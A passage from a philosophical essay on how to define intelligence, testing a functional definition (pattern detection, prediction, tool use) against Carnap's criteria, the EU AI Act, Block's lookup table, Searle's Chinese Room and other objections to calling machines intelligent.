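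Another response is that a very good oracle would have to act. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that even deciding what to think about next is a kind of steering, and that good predictors sometimes need to run experiments. These are good reasons to expect powerful predictors to use tools, but they don't make action necessary. An oracle could answer many difficult questions using only the information it already had, and planning its own thoughts wouldn't change anything outside it.

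The better solution is to say that each of the three functions contributes separately to intelligence. A system that detects patterns and predicts well is then intelligent to some degree, and one that can also use its predictions to bring about results is more intelligent. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins but doesn't act on those predictions. It would be odd to say that it would become intelligent only if someone connected it to a robot that makes drugs.

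## What the definition lets in and keeps out

If each function contributes separately to intelligence, a system can qualify by performing just one of them. The definition might therefore include thermostats and pocket calculators, which hardly anyone considers intelligent. Whether this is a serious fault depends on what a good definition has to achieve.

### Carnap's four tests

Rudolf Carnap worked out his four tests for definitions in 1950, while trying to define probability. His method, explication, replaces a vague everyday concept with one exact enough for science. He judged a replacement against its rivals by its similarity to the ordinary concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and Joseph Chen's *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) both apply these tests to intelligence.

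A definition passes the test of similarity if it fits most of the cases in which people already use the word. Carnap's example is "fish", which once covered whales and seals. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes them because it served their work better. Wang thinks a definition of intelligence must cover an ordinary human being, and must not rule out animals or aliens just because they differ from people. But it shouldn't let in everything, and Wang notes that most people don't consider a program for sorting or arithmetic intelligent.

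Exactness means the rules for using the word are clear. Defining intelligence as "thinking" or "understanding" fails this test because those words are just as vague. Chen adds that the terms must mean the same thing for people and machines. "Memory" doesn't, since an engineer can add memory to a computer but not to a person.

Carnap called a concept fruitful if it helps scientists state general laws. Nobody can know in advance whether a concept will do this, so Chen looks for two signs: whether researchers can test for the property with reasonable resources, and whether the results predict performance outside the test. Simplicity matters least, and Carnap used it mainly to choose between concepts that were about equally fruitful.

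The tests can conflict. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 meters would be exact and simple, but would have nothing to do with what people mean by the word. Wang concludes that every definition is a compromise, and that researchers will weigh the tests differently.

The definition by pattern detection, prediction and tool use does well on exactness and fruitfulness. Generalization error and the log score apply to both people and machines, and experiments can measure them. Tool use is harder to score because the score depends on which result the user wants. The definition's three parts make it somewhat less simple, but it does worst on similarity to the ordinary concept of intelligence, because it may include too much.

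### Chen's comparison of six definitions

Chen uses Carnap's tests to compare six definitions, and finds a serious problem with each.

| Intelligence as | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| What IQ tests measure | Predicts school results well in people | Leaves out animals and infants, and developers can train a machine for the test |
| Solving complex problems | Matches how AI researchers use benchmarks | "Complex" means different things for different solvers |
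| Maximizing reward | Simple, and useful in training AI | Nobody can compare a person's inner rewards with a machine's |
| Adapting to environments | Close to a consensus among experts | Lets in bacteria and viruses |
| Learning efficiently | Doesn't favor whoever has the most data | Makes children more intelligent than adults |
| Predicting accurately | Simple and easy to test | Lets in weather forecasting systems, and doesn't explain intelligent action |

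Chen thinks prediction comes closest to defining intelligence, but expands the definition to the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the prediction. Suppose two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price drops. The other reserves the olive presses cheaply and rents them out at a profit when everybody needs one. They predicted equally well, but Chen considers the second person more intelligent for making better use of the prediction.

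Chen concludes that today's AI agents aren't intelligent under this definition because they predict only in response to an input and don't pursue any benefit of their own. Neither reason is convincing. An agent that reads an error message and tries a different repair has revised its expectations and acted on the new ones. Chen divides the ability to benefit from predictions into thinking of possible actions and judging the value of their results, and a chess engine does both. Chen also counts people as benefiting when the gain goes to their family, so the benefit doesn't have to go to the one who acts. Without the requirement that agents benefit themselves, Chen's definition is very close to combining prediction with actions chosen for their results.

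Wang instead defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system that already has a perfect procedure for a problem, and enough time to run it, doesn't need intelligence to solve it. In a 2018 survey that Chen cites, 56 percent of the experts agreed with this definition, more than with any of the other eight. Wang's definition excludes conventional software, which people don't usually call intelligent. It also implies that a program could become less intelligent if it gained a perfect method for everything it does, even though its results would improve.

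### Thermostats, calculators and other hard cases

In 1979, the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that it can make sense to ascribe beliefs even to a thermostat, such as the belief that the room is too cold. People often use thermostats as an objection to functional definitions of intelligence. *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a textbook chapter on artint.info, counts thermostats as agents, which it defines as anything that acts in an environment. But an agent isn't necessarily intelligent. The chapter's marks of intelligent action include learning from experience, considering long-term consequences and adjusting to new goals, and a simple thermostat does none of these.

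A simple thermostat doesn't meet the three-part definition. In an old-fashioned one, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the heating. The thermostat changes its environment, but it doesn't detect patterns, predict anything or choose between actions based on their results.

The definition includes a learning thermostat. Suppose it records that the house warms by two degrees an hour on mild days and one degree an hour in frost. To raise the temperature from 16 to 20 degrees by seven in the morning, it starts the heating at five on a mild day and at three in frost. It has found a pattern, used it to predict how long the heating will take, and chosen a start time that gets the house warm by seven. It seems reasonable to call this slightly intelligent, and manufacturers already call such devices "smart".

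A pocket calculator applies rules of arithmetic that an engineer built in. It didn't find those rules, and it doesn't forecast anything or choose between actions, so the definition excludes it, which agrees with ordinary usage. The small network that learned to add modulo 113 did find its rule from examples, and it showed intelligence in learning it. Once training ended, though, the network only applied that rule, and it would be odd to call it more intelligent at that point than a calculator that gives the same answers. An LLM can go on picking up regularities from a new text as it reads, even though its weights no longer change.

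Bacteria also act on rules that they didn't find for themselves. The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims straight for a while, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It compares the current concentration of food with that of a few seconds ago and tumbles less often if the concentration is rising, as if a recent rise meant more food ahead. In 2009, Amir Mitchell and colleagues found that *E. coli* also anticipates changes in its food. In the gut, it usually meets lactose before another sugar, maltose, and lactose alone switches on some of its genes for digesting maltose.

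This is modest prediction followed by useful action. But the response to this regularity evolved over many generations, and the individual bacterium inherits it. Wang counts only adaptation within a single lifetime as intelligence, and attributes the rest to the evolution of the species. On the three-part definition, a bacterium gets little or no credit for detecting patterns and a small amount for predicting and acting. Excluding bacteria completely would mean denying that they predict at all, which is hard to defend given the maltose experiment, though some people will find even this much credit too generous.

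The stock market, which the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies counts as a predictor, raises a different difficulty because its parts are already intelligent. The market still counts as a predictor separately from its traders, because the price combines what they all know and so is usually more accurate than almost any one of them. The artint.info chapter similarly suggests that an ant colony can act more intelligently than any of its ants, and that a company can be more intelligent than any one person. Calling a market intelligent sounds odd mainly because it suggests a single mind that wants something, but under this definition it means only that the market predicts, in one narrow field.

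A chess engine clearly predicts and chooses. The basic method, called minimax, assumes the opponent will make the reply worst for the program. Suppose one move allows replies leading to positions worth 5 or −3 to the program, and another allows replies worth 1 or 2. The program values the first move at −3 and the second at 1, so it plays the second. The engine Stockfish also evaluates positions with a neural network trained on a vast number of examples, so it detects patterns as well.

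Wang objects that people don't usually consider it intelligent to solve a problem by going through every possibility. The objection applies to noughts and crosses, which has only 255,168 possible games, so a program can check them all and never lose. Chess has roughly 10⁴⁴ legal positions, so an engine can't check everything and has to select the moves most worth examining. Calling Stockfish intelligent at chess therefore departs only slightly from ordinary usage. Calling the noughts-and-crosses program intelligent is a real drawback of the definition, though a small one if the program gets very little credit.

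### Degrees or a threshold

Most of these verdicts depend on treating intelligence as a matter of degree. Carnap distinguished concepts that classify things, such as "warm", from concepts that compare them, such as "warmer", and concepts that measure them, such as "temperature". Measuring concepts are generally the most useful in science, and classifying concepts the least. On this view, asking how well a system must predict before it has intelligence is as pointless as asking how hot an object must be before it has a temperature.

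Temperature has a single scale, however, whereas the definition has three functions and no way to weigh them against each other. The safest rule is to call one system more intelligent than another in a given field only if it is at least as good at every function and better at one. By this rule, Stockfish is more intelligent at chess than a program that looks only one move ahead. Whether AlphaFold is more intelligent than Stockfish has no answer, just as we can't say which of two boxes is bigger if we compare only length and width, and one is longer and the other wider.

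The opposite worry is that a concept that applies to everything is useless. Wang discusses a proposal by the computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford that all of computer science is part of AI, and asks why anyone would then need a separate term for AI. Wang accepts that intelligence comes in degrees but gives conventional programs none, which is consistent because a scale can have a zero. The three-part definition does exclude some things, since a simple thermostat, a calculator and a rock all score zero on it.

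A threshold above zero is harder to justify. According to the *Nature* commentary on general intelligence, as quoted by Daily Nous, "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary." The commentary relies instead on clear cases, counting people as generally intelligent and a pocket calculator as not. Clear cases are enough for most discussion, but they don't help anyone decide a case in between.

### Where the law draws a line

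Lawmakers can't leave the question open, because a company has to know whether a law applies to its product. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that the European Union's AI Act covers only systems that meet its definition of an AI system. According to ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after people start using it, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions "that can influence ...".

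The wording closely follows the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, which revised its definition in 2023. Both definitions are largely functional. They mention prediction and influence on an environment, and neither requires consciousness or a resemblance to the human brain.

Almost everything then depends on the word "infers". The Commission's guidelines exclude several kinds of simple system, which the law firm Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* summarizes:

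- Basic data processing, such as sorting a database, follows fixed instructions without learning or reasoning.
- Classical heuristics rely on rules or trial and error instead of learning from data. Privacy World's *Understanding the Scope of Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Definition* (2025) gives the example of a chess program that uses only minimax.
- Simple prediction systems use basic statistics, such as estimating a future share price by averaging past ones.
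- Systems that improve or speed up traditional mathematical optimization can infer, but do not go beyond basic data processing.

According to Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), these systems are excluded because they have only a limited capacity to analyze patterns and adjust their outputs on their own. This is a threshold on pattern detection, but the Commission applies it by looking at a system's methods as well as its results. A minimax program that beats most people at chess could therefore fall outside the law, while a much weaker program that learned from examples could fall inside it. The three-part definition would rank the minimax program higher, at least for choosing moves.

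The line is also hard to apply. Reed Smith mentions linear and logistic regression, standard ways of fitting a formula to data, in connection with the exclusion for optimization. Yet a bank can use logistic regression to detect patterns in past loans and predict which new applicants are likely to repay, which matters greatly to those applicants. ICCL, an Irish civil liberties organization, complained the day after publication that the guidelines fail to make the definition clear.

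The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission plans to update them as new cases arise, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*. Lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The Commission's original proposal for the amendment, from November 2025, left the definition of an AI system unchanged.

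The law exists to manage risk, so it can reasonably ignore a chess program however well it plays. Its exclusions are therefore weak evidence about which systems are intelligent. But they do show that people who need a yes-or-no answer can draw a workable line on a graded property, as lawmakers also do with age and blood alcohol, and that the best place for the line depends on its purpose.

### The lookup table

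A harder test for the definition is a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which could not be built in practice. It holds a conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the exchange so far and gives the next line. Its replies would be as good as a person's, but Block thought it obviously had no intelligence of its own.

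The philosopher Tim Maudlin revived the argument in 2026, in a comment at Daily Nous on the *Nature* commentary. He writes that a large enough table could handle any task that uses only typed inputs and outputs, and that the only intelligence involved would be its programmers'. Good answers are normally evidence of intelligence in a person because we know that the person has a human brain and isn't secretly reading from a phone. Maudlin compares this to judging at a glance that the fruit in a shop grew on a tree, which is sensible until you learn that somebody has been making convincing imitations.

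Chess has real lookup tables, called endgame tablebases, which list the result of perfect play for every position with seven pieces or fewer, more than 400 trillion in all. A program can play these endings perfectly by looking up the position after each possible move. The software that built the tables worked backward from checkmate, but the finished tables only store the results.

A table for conversation would be far larger. If the vocabulary has 50,000 words, the number of possible inputs of 100 words is

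50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰.

Most possible inputs would be nonsense, and Block's machine needs to store only the sensible ones, but there would still be too many. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ inputs of 100 words. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store about 10²⁰ inputs.

Maudlin replies that the table's size doesn't matter. The table shows that a system without intelligence could give the right answers, which is enough to refute any definition based only on answers. He is right about this. A definition should also classify imaginary cases correctly, and the fact that the table wouldn't fit in the universe doesn't explain why it lacks intelligence.

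Size matters a great deal, however, for deciding what a real machine is doing, and Maudlin himself says that we should take all the available evidence into account. An LLM with a trillion weights of 16 bits each takes up about 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. If it gives good answers to a wide range of new 100-word questions, it can't be getting them from a complete table, because no such table would fit. Maudlin's further claim that LLMs prove an unintelligent system with generally good outputs doesn't need to be bigger than the universe assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the question at issue and which the table example can't settle, because an LLM isn't a table of that kind.

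### Requiring a compact process

The natural repair is to require that the answers come from a compact general process. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, turns this idea into a formula. The intelligence density of a system S is

I(S) = log₂ N(S) / C(S),

where N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce in response to different inputs, and C is the number of bits needed to describe the system completely. Two outputs are independent if knowing one hardly helps to predict the other. A river, for example, responds to a slightly steeper slope in almost the same way as before, so its many responses count as about one.

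Multiplication shows how the formula works. A table of the 100 products of single digits takes about 700 bits, at seven bits each, so its density is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.009. A table of products up to 99 × 99 has 10,000 entries of up to 14 bits, and its density falls to about 0.0001. Choi estimates that the rules of long multiplication, including the single-digit table, take about 800 bits. They work for numbers with any number of digits, n, and their density is about

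6.6n / 800.

This density is 0.017 for two-digit numbers and 0.83 for 100-digit numbers, and it keeps growing. Choi says that a system "knows" a field if its description stays the same size while the number of independent outputs grows without limit. By this criterion, a table only memorizes, because it has to grow with every new answer. Choi calculates a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ for Block's machine with a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

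Choi doesn't object to a system storing some answers, as long as it can also solve problems whose answers it hasn't stored. People memorize the single-digit multiplication table because it saves time, and they can still work out 743 × 862 on paper. Similarly, an LLM that has memorized parts of its training text may also have learned general rules.

The link between prediction and compression also supports requiring compactness, so the requirement is justified by more than the need to exclude an awkward case. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) proves that good models of the type used in LLMs are equivalent, in a precise sense, to good compression schemes of a certain kind.

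As a complete definition of intelligence, though, Choi's formula lets in too much. By this formula, a program that adds numbers of any length "knows" addition, and Wang is surely right that most people wouldn't call it intelligent. An adding circuit of fixed width fails because handling numbers twice as long takes about twice as much hardware. That difference hardly seems enough to separate knowing addition from not knowing it. The formula also doesn't test whether the outputs are correct. Choi admits that a source of truly random numbers technically passes, and deals with this by treating correctness separately.

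Adding compactness as a condition on the three functions, instead of replacing them with it, mostly solves these problems. A system is intelligent to the extent that it detects patterns, predicts or acts to get results by a process much smaller than a list of the answers. The addition program still fails because it performs none of the functions, and Block's machine fails because its process is such a list. The noughts-and-crosses program counts as only very slightly intelligent, because a complete list of the right moves would cover only a few thousand positions and wouldn't be much longer than the program.

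The condition has to apply to all three functions. A lookup table can't detect patterns in the required sense, since every case is already on its list. But it could still contain excellent forecasts and chess moves. Because each function counts separately, the table would qualify as a predictor or a chess player if the condition applied only to pattern detection.

This amended definition no longer depends only on inputs and outputs. Two machines could give identical answers to every question and still differ in intelligence, because one computes the answers and the other looks them up. Sritriratanarak and Garcia's rule that a test should treat the system as a black box is not quite enough, because for any finite test there is a possible table that would pass, even though every table has some question too long for it to answer.

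The definition is still functional in the philosophers' broader sense, which considers a system's internal states but not what it is made of. Applying it doesn't always require understanding how the machine works, because knowing how much a computer can store is often enough to rule out a lookup table.

If the process matters, a critic may ask why only its size should matter. Maudlin thinks an intelligent system must produce its answers in a way that is appropriately similar to ours. The definition uses compactness rather than similarity to humans because a short rule that fits many cases is very likely to work on new ones too, as the addition example showed. A Martian with a very different brain could find such rules as well as we can. John Searle's Chinese Room is a more direct challenge, because the person in it follows general rules and, Searle argues, still understands nothing.

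## Whether performing the functions is enough

Many people accept that AI systems do remarkable things but deny that their intelligence is genuine. "Genuine" can describe the results, the process or the understanding, and an objection to one may not apply to the others. Suppose a program translates a letter from Chinese into English. The results are genuine if the translation is accurate and the program really produced it. The Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing machine first shown in 1770, fails this test because a person hidden inside chose the moves. The process is genuine if the program worked out the translation in the right kind of way rather than, say, copying it from a list. The understanding is genuine if someone or something knows what the letter says, and perhaps also has the experience of reading it.

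The functional definition requires genuine results and a compact process, which excludes lookup tables. It doesn't require the process to resemble a human one or the system to have an inner grasp of meaning. Most of the famous objections are about understanding, though people often present them as evidence that the results are fake.

### Simulated storms and simulated sums

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle asks why anyone would expect a simulated mind to have thoughts, when nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn down the neighborhood or a simulated rainstorm to leave anyone drenched. He repeats the comparison in a book chapter, *Can Computers Think?* (1984).

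One answer is that some simulations do produce the real thing. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator adding 17 and 25 really does add them and gets 42. A simulated game of chess is a game of chess. A storm is different because it consists of moving air and water, and the computer moves neither. Likewise, a simulated kidney does not clean blood. The question is therefore whether intelligence is more like calculation or more like a storm.

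Under the functional definition, intelligence is more like calculation. Detecting a pattern produces a classification and predicting produces a probability. Both are information, which a simulation can produce in full. A weather model that simulates a storm produces no rain, but it does forecast the storm, and forecasting is the function in question. Acting on the world takes more than information, but a program can act once someone connects it to the right equipment. For example, after the agent in the online shop corrected the tax rate, customers paid the right tax.

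Searle accepts part of this when he says that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities, but no intentionality". Intentionality means being about something, as the belief that it is raining is about the weather. A computer that prints "4" doesn't know that "4" means four, so on Searle's view the symbols mean something only to the people who read them. This is plausible for a calculator, whose digits could stand for anything. It is less plausible that the results of a system that acts depend on a reader. When an autopilot lands a plane, the plane is on the ground however anyone interprets the symbols in the autopilot's computer. The storm comparison therefore shows only that a simulation might leave out understanding, not that a machine's results are fake. Searle argues separately that a simulation does leave out understanding.

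Salvaggio (2026) raises a different objection in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, arguing that it is circular to judge language models by their language, because engineers build them to produce the language that people take as a sign of thought. On this view, a model that passes the bar exam only behaves as if it knows the law. But Salvaggio makes an exception for programming. Code either runs or doesn't, so a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

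That exception is broad. Developers do train models to sound knowledgeable, so a confident tone is poor evidence of knowledge. But a laboratory can measure a protein's shape, a computer can check a proof line by line, and anyone can compare a forecast with the next day's weather. Sounding right doesn't help a model pass any of these tests. Salvaggio is more persuasive about writing that has to come from experience, such as an account of being beaten by the police. A model can write one, but it would be false, because nobody has beaten the model. This limits what a model can truthfully report about itself, but it has little bearing on how well the model detects patterns or predicts.

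### Searle's Chinese Room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, which arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but a reader can infer that he didn't. The programs could answer such questions correctly because they contained an outline of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the programs literally understood the stories.

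Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to which others, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside are handing in stories and questions, or that he is handing out answers. With good enough rules, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't know what any of them mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* condenses the reasoning into two premises and a conclusion. Searle calls the view that running the right program is enough to have a mind "strong AI."

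1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system. He does the job of a computer's processor, and nobody claims that the processor understands Chinese. The whole system, which includes the rule book and his notes, might understand it, just as a brain can understand English although no single neuron does. Searle answers that he could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means.

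His answer assumes that if anything in his head understood Chinese, he would know about it. The philosopher David Cole gives a good reason to doubt this. If the people outside asked in Chinese how tall he is and what he had for breakfast, Searle couldn't read the questions, so the answers would reflect whatever memories and opinions the program supplies, not his. If anything understands Chinese here, it is not Searle, so his ignorance doesn't show that nothing does. Ned Block, who devised the lookup-table machine, also thinks the case would be more like two people sharing one head.

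Searle and many others find it absurd that a man and some bits of paper could jointly understand anything. There is reason to distrust this reaction. An LLM that uses a trillion weights for each token performs about two trillion simple operations to produce it. At one operation a second, Searle would need more than 60,000 years per token. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compare him to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't be an electromagnetic wave. The magnet does make waves, but their frequency is far too low to see. Tim Maudlin rightly objects that a very slow thinker could still be thinking, but the comparison only has to show that we can't judge an enormous, fast process by imagining a small, slow one.

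Searle extends his argument to a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagines a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes that matches the brain's connections, and says that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He argues that the simulation copies the pattern of the brain's activity but not its causal powers, which he compares to a plant's power to make sugar. He allows that Martians made of different stuff might have the same powers, but doesn't explain what these are. In 1980 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described what Searle's view would imply if surgeons replaced your neurons one at a time with chips that did exactly the same job. You would go on talking as before, but at some point you would stop meaning anything by it, and nothing you said or did would reveal when.

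These replies show that the room doesn't prove a computer can't understand Chinese, but they don't prove that a computer can. It matters more for the functional definition that Searle grants at the outset that the room answers as well as a native speaker. Its results are genuine even if Searle is right that it lacks understanding. The psychologist Steven Pinker complains that Searle is merely exploring when English speakers are willing to use the word "understand". That is a little unfair, because Searle later tied understanding closely to consciousness, and whether a machine is conscious is a question of fact, though a separate one from how well it answers.

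### Whether text alone can teach meaning

Searle thought the room illustrated a more general truth. *Can Computers Think?* argues that programs consist only of syntax, or rules for handling symbols by their form, while minds also have semantics, because their thoughts are about things. Syntax is not enough for semantics, it concludes, so no program is enough for a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a parody by David Chalmers: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. Searle's argument wrongly treats a running program as if it were only a text. A recipe does nothing by itself, but a cook who follows it uses real flour. Similarly, a computer that runs a program is a physical machine with physical effects.

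The parody doesn't explain how a language model's symbols could be about anything outside the text. In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model can't learn meaning from text alone. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate by it, which usually concerns things outside language. Because the training text contains only the expressions, they argue, a model can't learn which intents go with them.

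In Bender and Koller's best-known illustration, two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which words tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It manages small talk well enough, but then the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus couldn't help, because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

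The illustration includes a prediction about performance that can be tested on current systems. When Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced nonsense. Leading chatbots now give sensible advice about using sticks against a bear. They are not a perfect test, because they were trained on survival manuals that the octopus never saw. Many were also trained on pictures, while Bender and Koller's argument covers only training on pure form.

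Studies of text-only models are more informative. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that such models represent color words in an arrangement that partly matches human color perception. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 a few color words paired with numerical color codes, and it could then often name colors that were not among the examples. It did worse when they paired the words and codes at random, so that the codes no longer preserved the relations between the colors. The model had evidently learned these relations from text and needed only a few examples to map them onto the codes.

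People can learn in a similar way. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues reported in 2021 that adults blind from birth reason about color much as sighted adults do. For example, both groups expect that two pieces of the same natural material are more likely to match in color than two cars. Blind people have other senses and live among the things that others describe to them, so they are not in the octopus's position. Still, they learn a great deal about color from what other people say.

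Text therefore carries much more information about the world than the octopus story suggests, though surely not everything. A critic can still insist that a model means nothing by the word "red", however well it uses the word. The objection then no longer predicts that the model will fail at anything, and it becomes Searle's objection about understanding.

### Whether intelligence needs a body

Most people learned what a hamburger is by seeing and eating one. Searle argues that putting a computer in a robot with cameras and arms would not let it learn this too. If he sat in a room inside the robot's head, the camera's signals would reach him as more meaningless symbols, and he would not know that one of them arrived whenever the robot picked up a hamburger. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this showed only that a man shuffling symbols is the wrong kind of link between a robot and the world.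 He thought a different link might work, but admitted that nobody knew what the right one was.

Another reason to require a body is that intelligent behavior depends on feedback. Will Conner, commenting at Daily Nous, suggests that many defenders of embodiment care about this feedback, and not about bodies for their own sake. If so, a software agent already has some of what they require, because it gets feedback from error messages. A chatbot still can't tie a shoelace, which counts against its generality. But paralysis doesn't remove a person's intelligence, so a system can also be intelligent without physical skill. If a body turned out to supply some missing ability, engineers could give the system one.

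The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, gives the body a deeper role. It says that intelligence in people belongs to the whole person, a unity of body and soul, whereas in AI the word is "understood functionally". Following Thomas Aquinas, it distinguishes two sides of human intelligence, *ratio* (step-by-step reasoning) and *intellectus* (the direct grasp of truth from which reasoning starts). It adds that human intelligence develops over a lifetime through experiences such as an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset. The note concludes that AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think".

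A functionalist can accept much of this as a description of human intelligence. Someone who has been seriously ill probably knows something about illness that no medical record contains. The disagreement is over whether anything without such a life can be intelligent. A description of people can't settle that, just as a complete description of birds wouldn't show that nothing else can fly.

The Vatican also has a moral worry that if people equate human intelligence with what machines do, they may start to value each other for the work they can perform, and so think less of an unconscious patient or a suffering old person. This is a real danger, but the note also says that human dignity doesn't depend on skills or achievements. If that is true, a machine could outperform people at every task without making anyone less valuable, so nobody has to deny its intelligence to protect vulnerable people.

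### Whether intelligence has a hidden nature

The philosopher Edward Feser, who also follows Aquinas, argued in a 2026 reply to the *Nature* commentary on general intelligence that functional definitions list the effects of intelligence but miss its nature. That would be like defining measles as a fever with red spots. The definition picks out most cases, but measles is an infection by a particular virus, and another illness can cause the same symptoms.

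This objection is good if intelligence is like measles, but if it is like an engine, no further nature is missing, because converting energy into motion is all there is to being an engine. Feser therefore needs an independent account of the nature of intelligence. In earlier work, he developed an argument by the philosopher James Ross that thought can't be a purely physical process. A calculator with an eight-digit display gives the right sum whenever the answer fits. Nothing about its behavior determines whether it is adding, with a limit on what it can show, or computing some other function that agrees with addition up to 99,999,999 and differs afterwards. A person who grasps addition, by contrast, definitely means addition. According to Feser, no physical facts could determine this, so the grasp must be immaterial.

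The argument proves less than Feser needs, because the same doubt arises about people, who also have finitely many neurons and give only finitely many answers in a lifetime. Saul Kripke, who made the puzzle famous in 1982, used it to question whether there is any fact about what a person means. One can conclude, as Feser does, that human thought is immaterial, or that meaning is never as definite as it feels. Either way, it doesn't follow that a machine will get any particular sum wrong.

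The philosopher Tim Crane denies that intelligence has a hidden nature. In an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, he calls "intelligent" an evaluative word, like "moral" or "rational". When we call someone's thinking intelligent, we are judging how well they think. Crane infers that there is no single scale of intelligence running from bacteria up to philosophers. His view agrees with the functional definition more than it conflicts with it, since the definition also judges performance and doesn't put all systems on a single scale.

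Crane objects instead that machines have no minds. Arnold's summary of the argument, which Crane accepts, starts from the premise that having a mind involves being an organism with a point of view. A model such as Claude answers hundreds of thousands of people at once, and if a single person produced all those answers, we would suspect a breakdown. Crane concludes that the model has no single point of view and therefore no mind.

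The answers don't come from one continuous process, which weakens this argument. All the conversations use the same weights, but each has its own text and normally proceeds without access to the others. Philosophers made a similar point about the Chinese Room. One computer can run two video game characters, one who knows only Chinese and one who knows only English, without producing a single confused speaker of both. If anything here has a point of view, it is more likely to be one conversation, or one agent, than the whole model. This doesn't show that a conversation has a point of view, and a conversation isn't an organism. But people can judge a chess move intelligent before they know who or what made it.

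### Whether the process has to be like ours

Some critics set consciousness aside and argue that machines reach their answers in the wrong way. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, divide human judgment into seven stages and compare each with what an LLM does. People first perceive a situation, including tone of voice, so they recognize the threat in "say that again and see what happens". A model that receives only the words may miss it. People then draw on memories of particular events, while the model relies on patterns in text. People can also notice that they are unsure, whereas the model, in this account, is forced to answer confidently.

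The paper describes an LLM's writing as a random walk through a network of words. At each step, the model picks a token according to its probability given the text so far, and nothing in this procedure favors true continuations over false ones. This description is accurate but incomplete, and a similar one fits people. Every word a teacher says in a geometry lesson has some probability given the words before it, but that doesn't show whether the teacher knows geometry. The important question is how the system arrives at its probabilities. An LLM can't store them for every possible text, so it has to calculate them, and the calculation may use a model of the text's subject, as it did in the Othello experiments.

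Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that LLMs represent the world at all. The Othello results are evidence against this empirical claim, at least for one very small world. Their claim about confidence is also too strong, because GPT-4's confidence in its answers closely matched its accuracy after its initial training, before it was trained further.

Their stronger point is that the world and other people constantly correct human judgment, while a model that only writes text gets no such correction as it works. An agent does get some, for example when a test fails. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that search engines and other tools make a model more convincing without making it more knowing. But Toolformer got about five times as many arithmetic problems right after it learned to use tools, so the tools improved its answers, not just its style.

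LLMs also need far more data than children do. Elisa Freschi, in a comment at Daily Nous, argues that a baby recognizes patterns, whereas an LLM learns only through the sheer amount of data. A child hears very roughly 100 million words by early adolescence, while Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, some 150,000 times as many. This is strong evidence that LLMs learn less efficiently than children, and probably in a different way. But whether they find patterns depends on how well they handle new cases, not on how much data they were trained on.

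In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to comparing people and LLMs as if both were black boxes that we can judge only by their outputs. Nobody fully understands how the human mind works, and we can't explain what people do without referring to their intelligence. But engineers built LLMs and know that they work by statistically predicting tokens. Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain the models' behavior without attributing intelligence to them. Showing that a machine has general intelligence would therefore require evidence that its known mechanism can't fully account for what it does.

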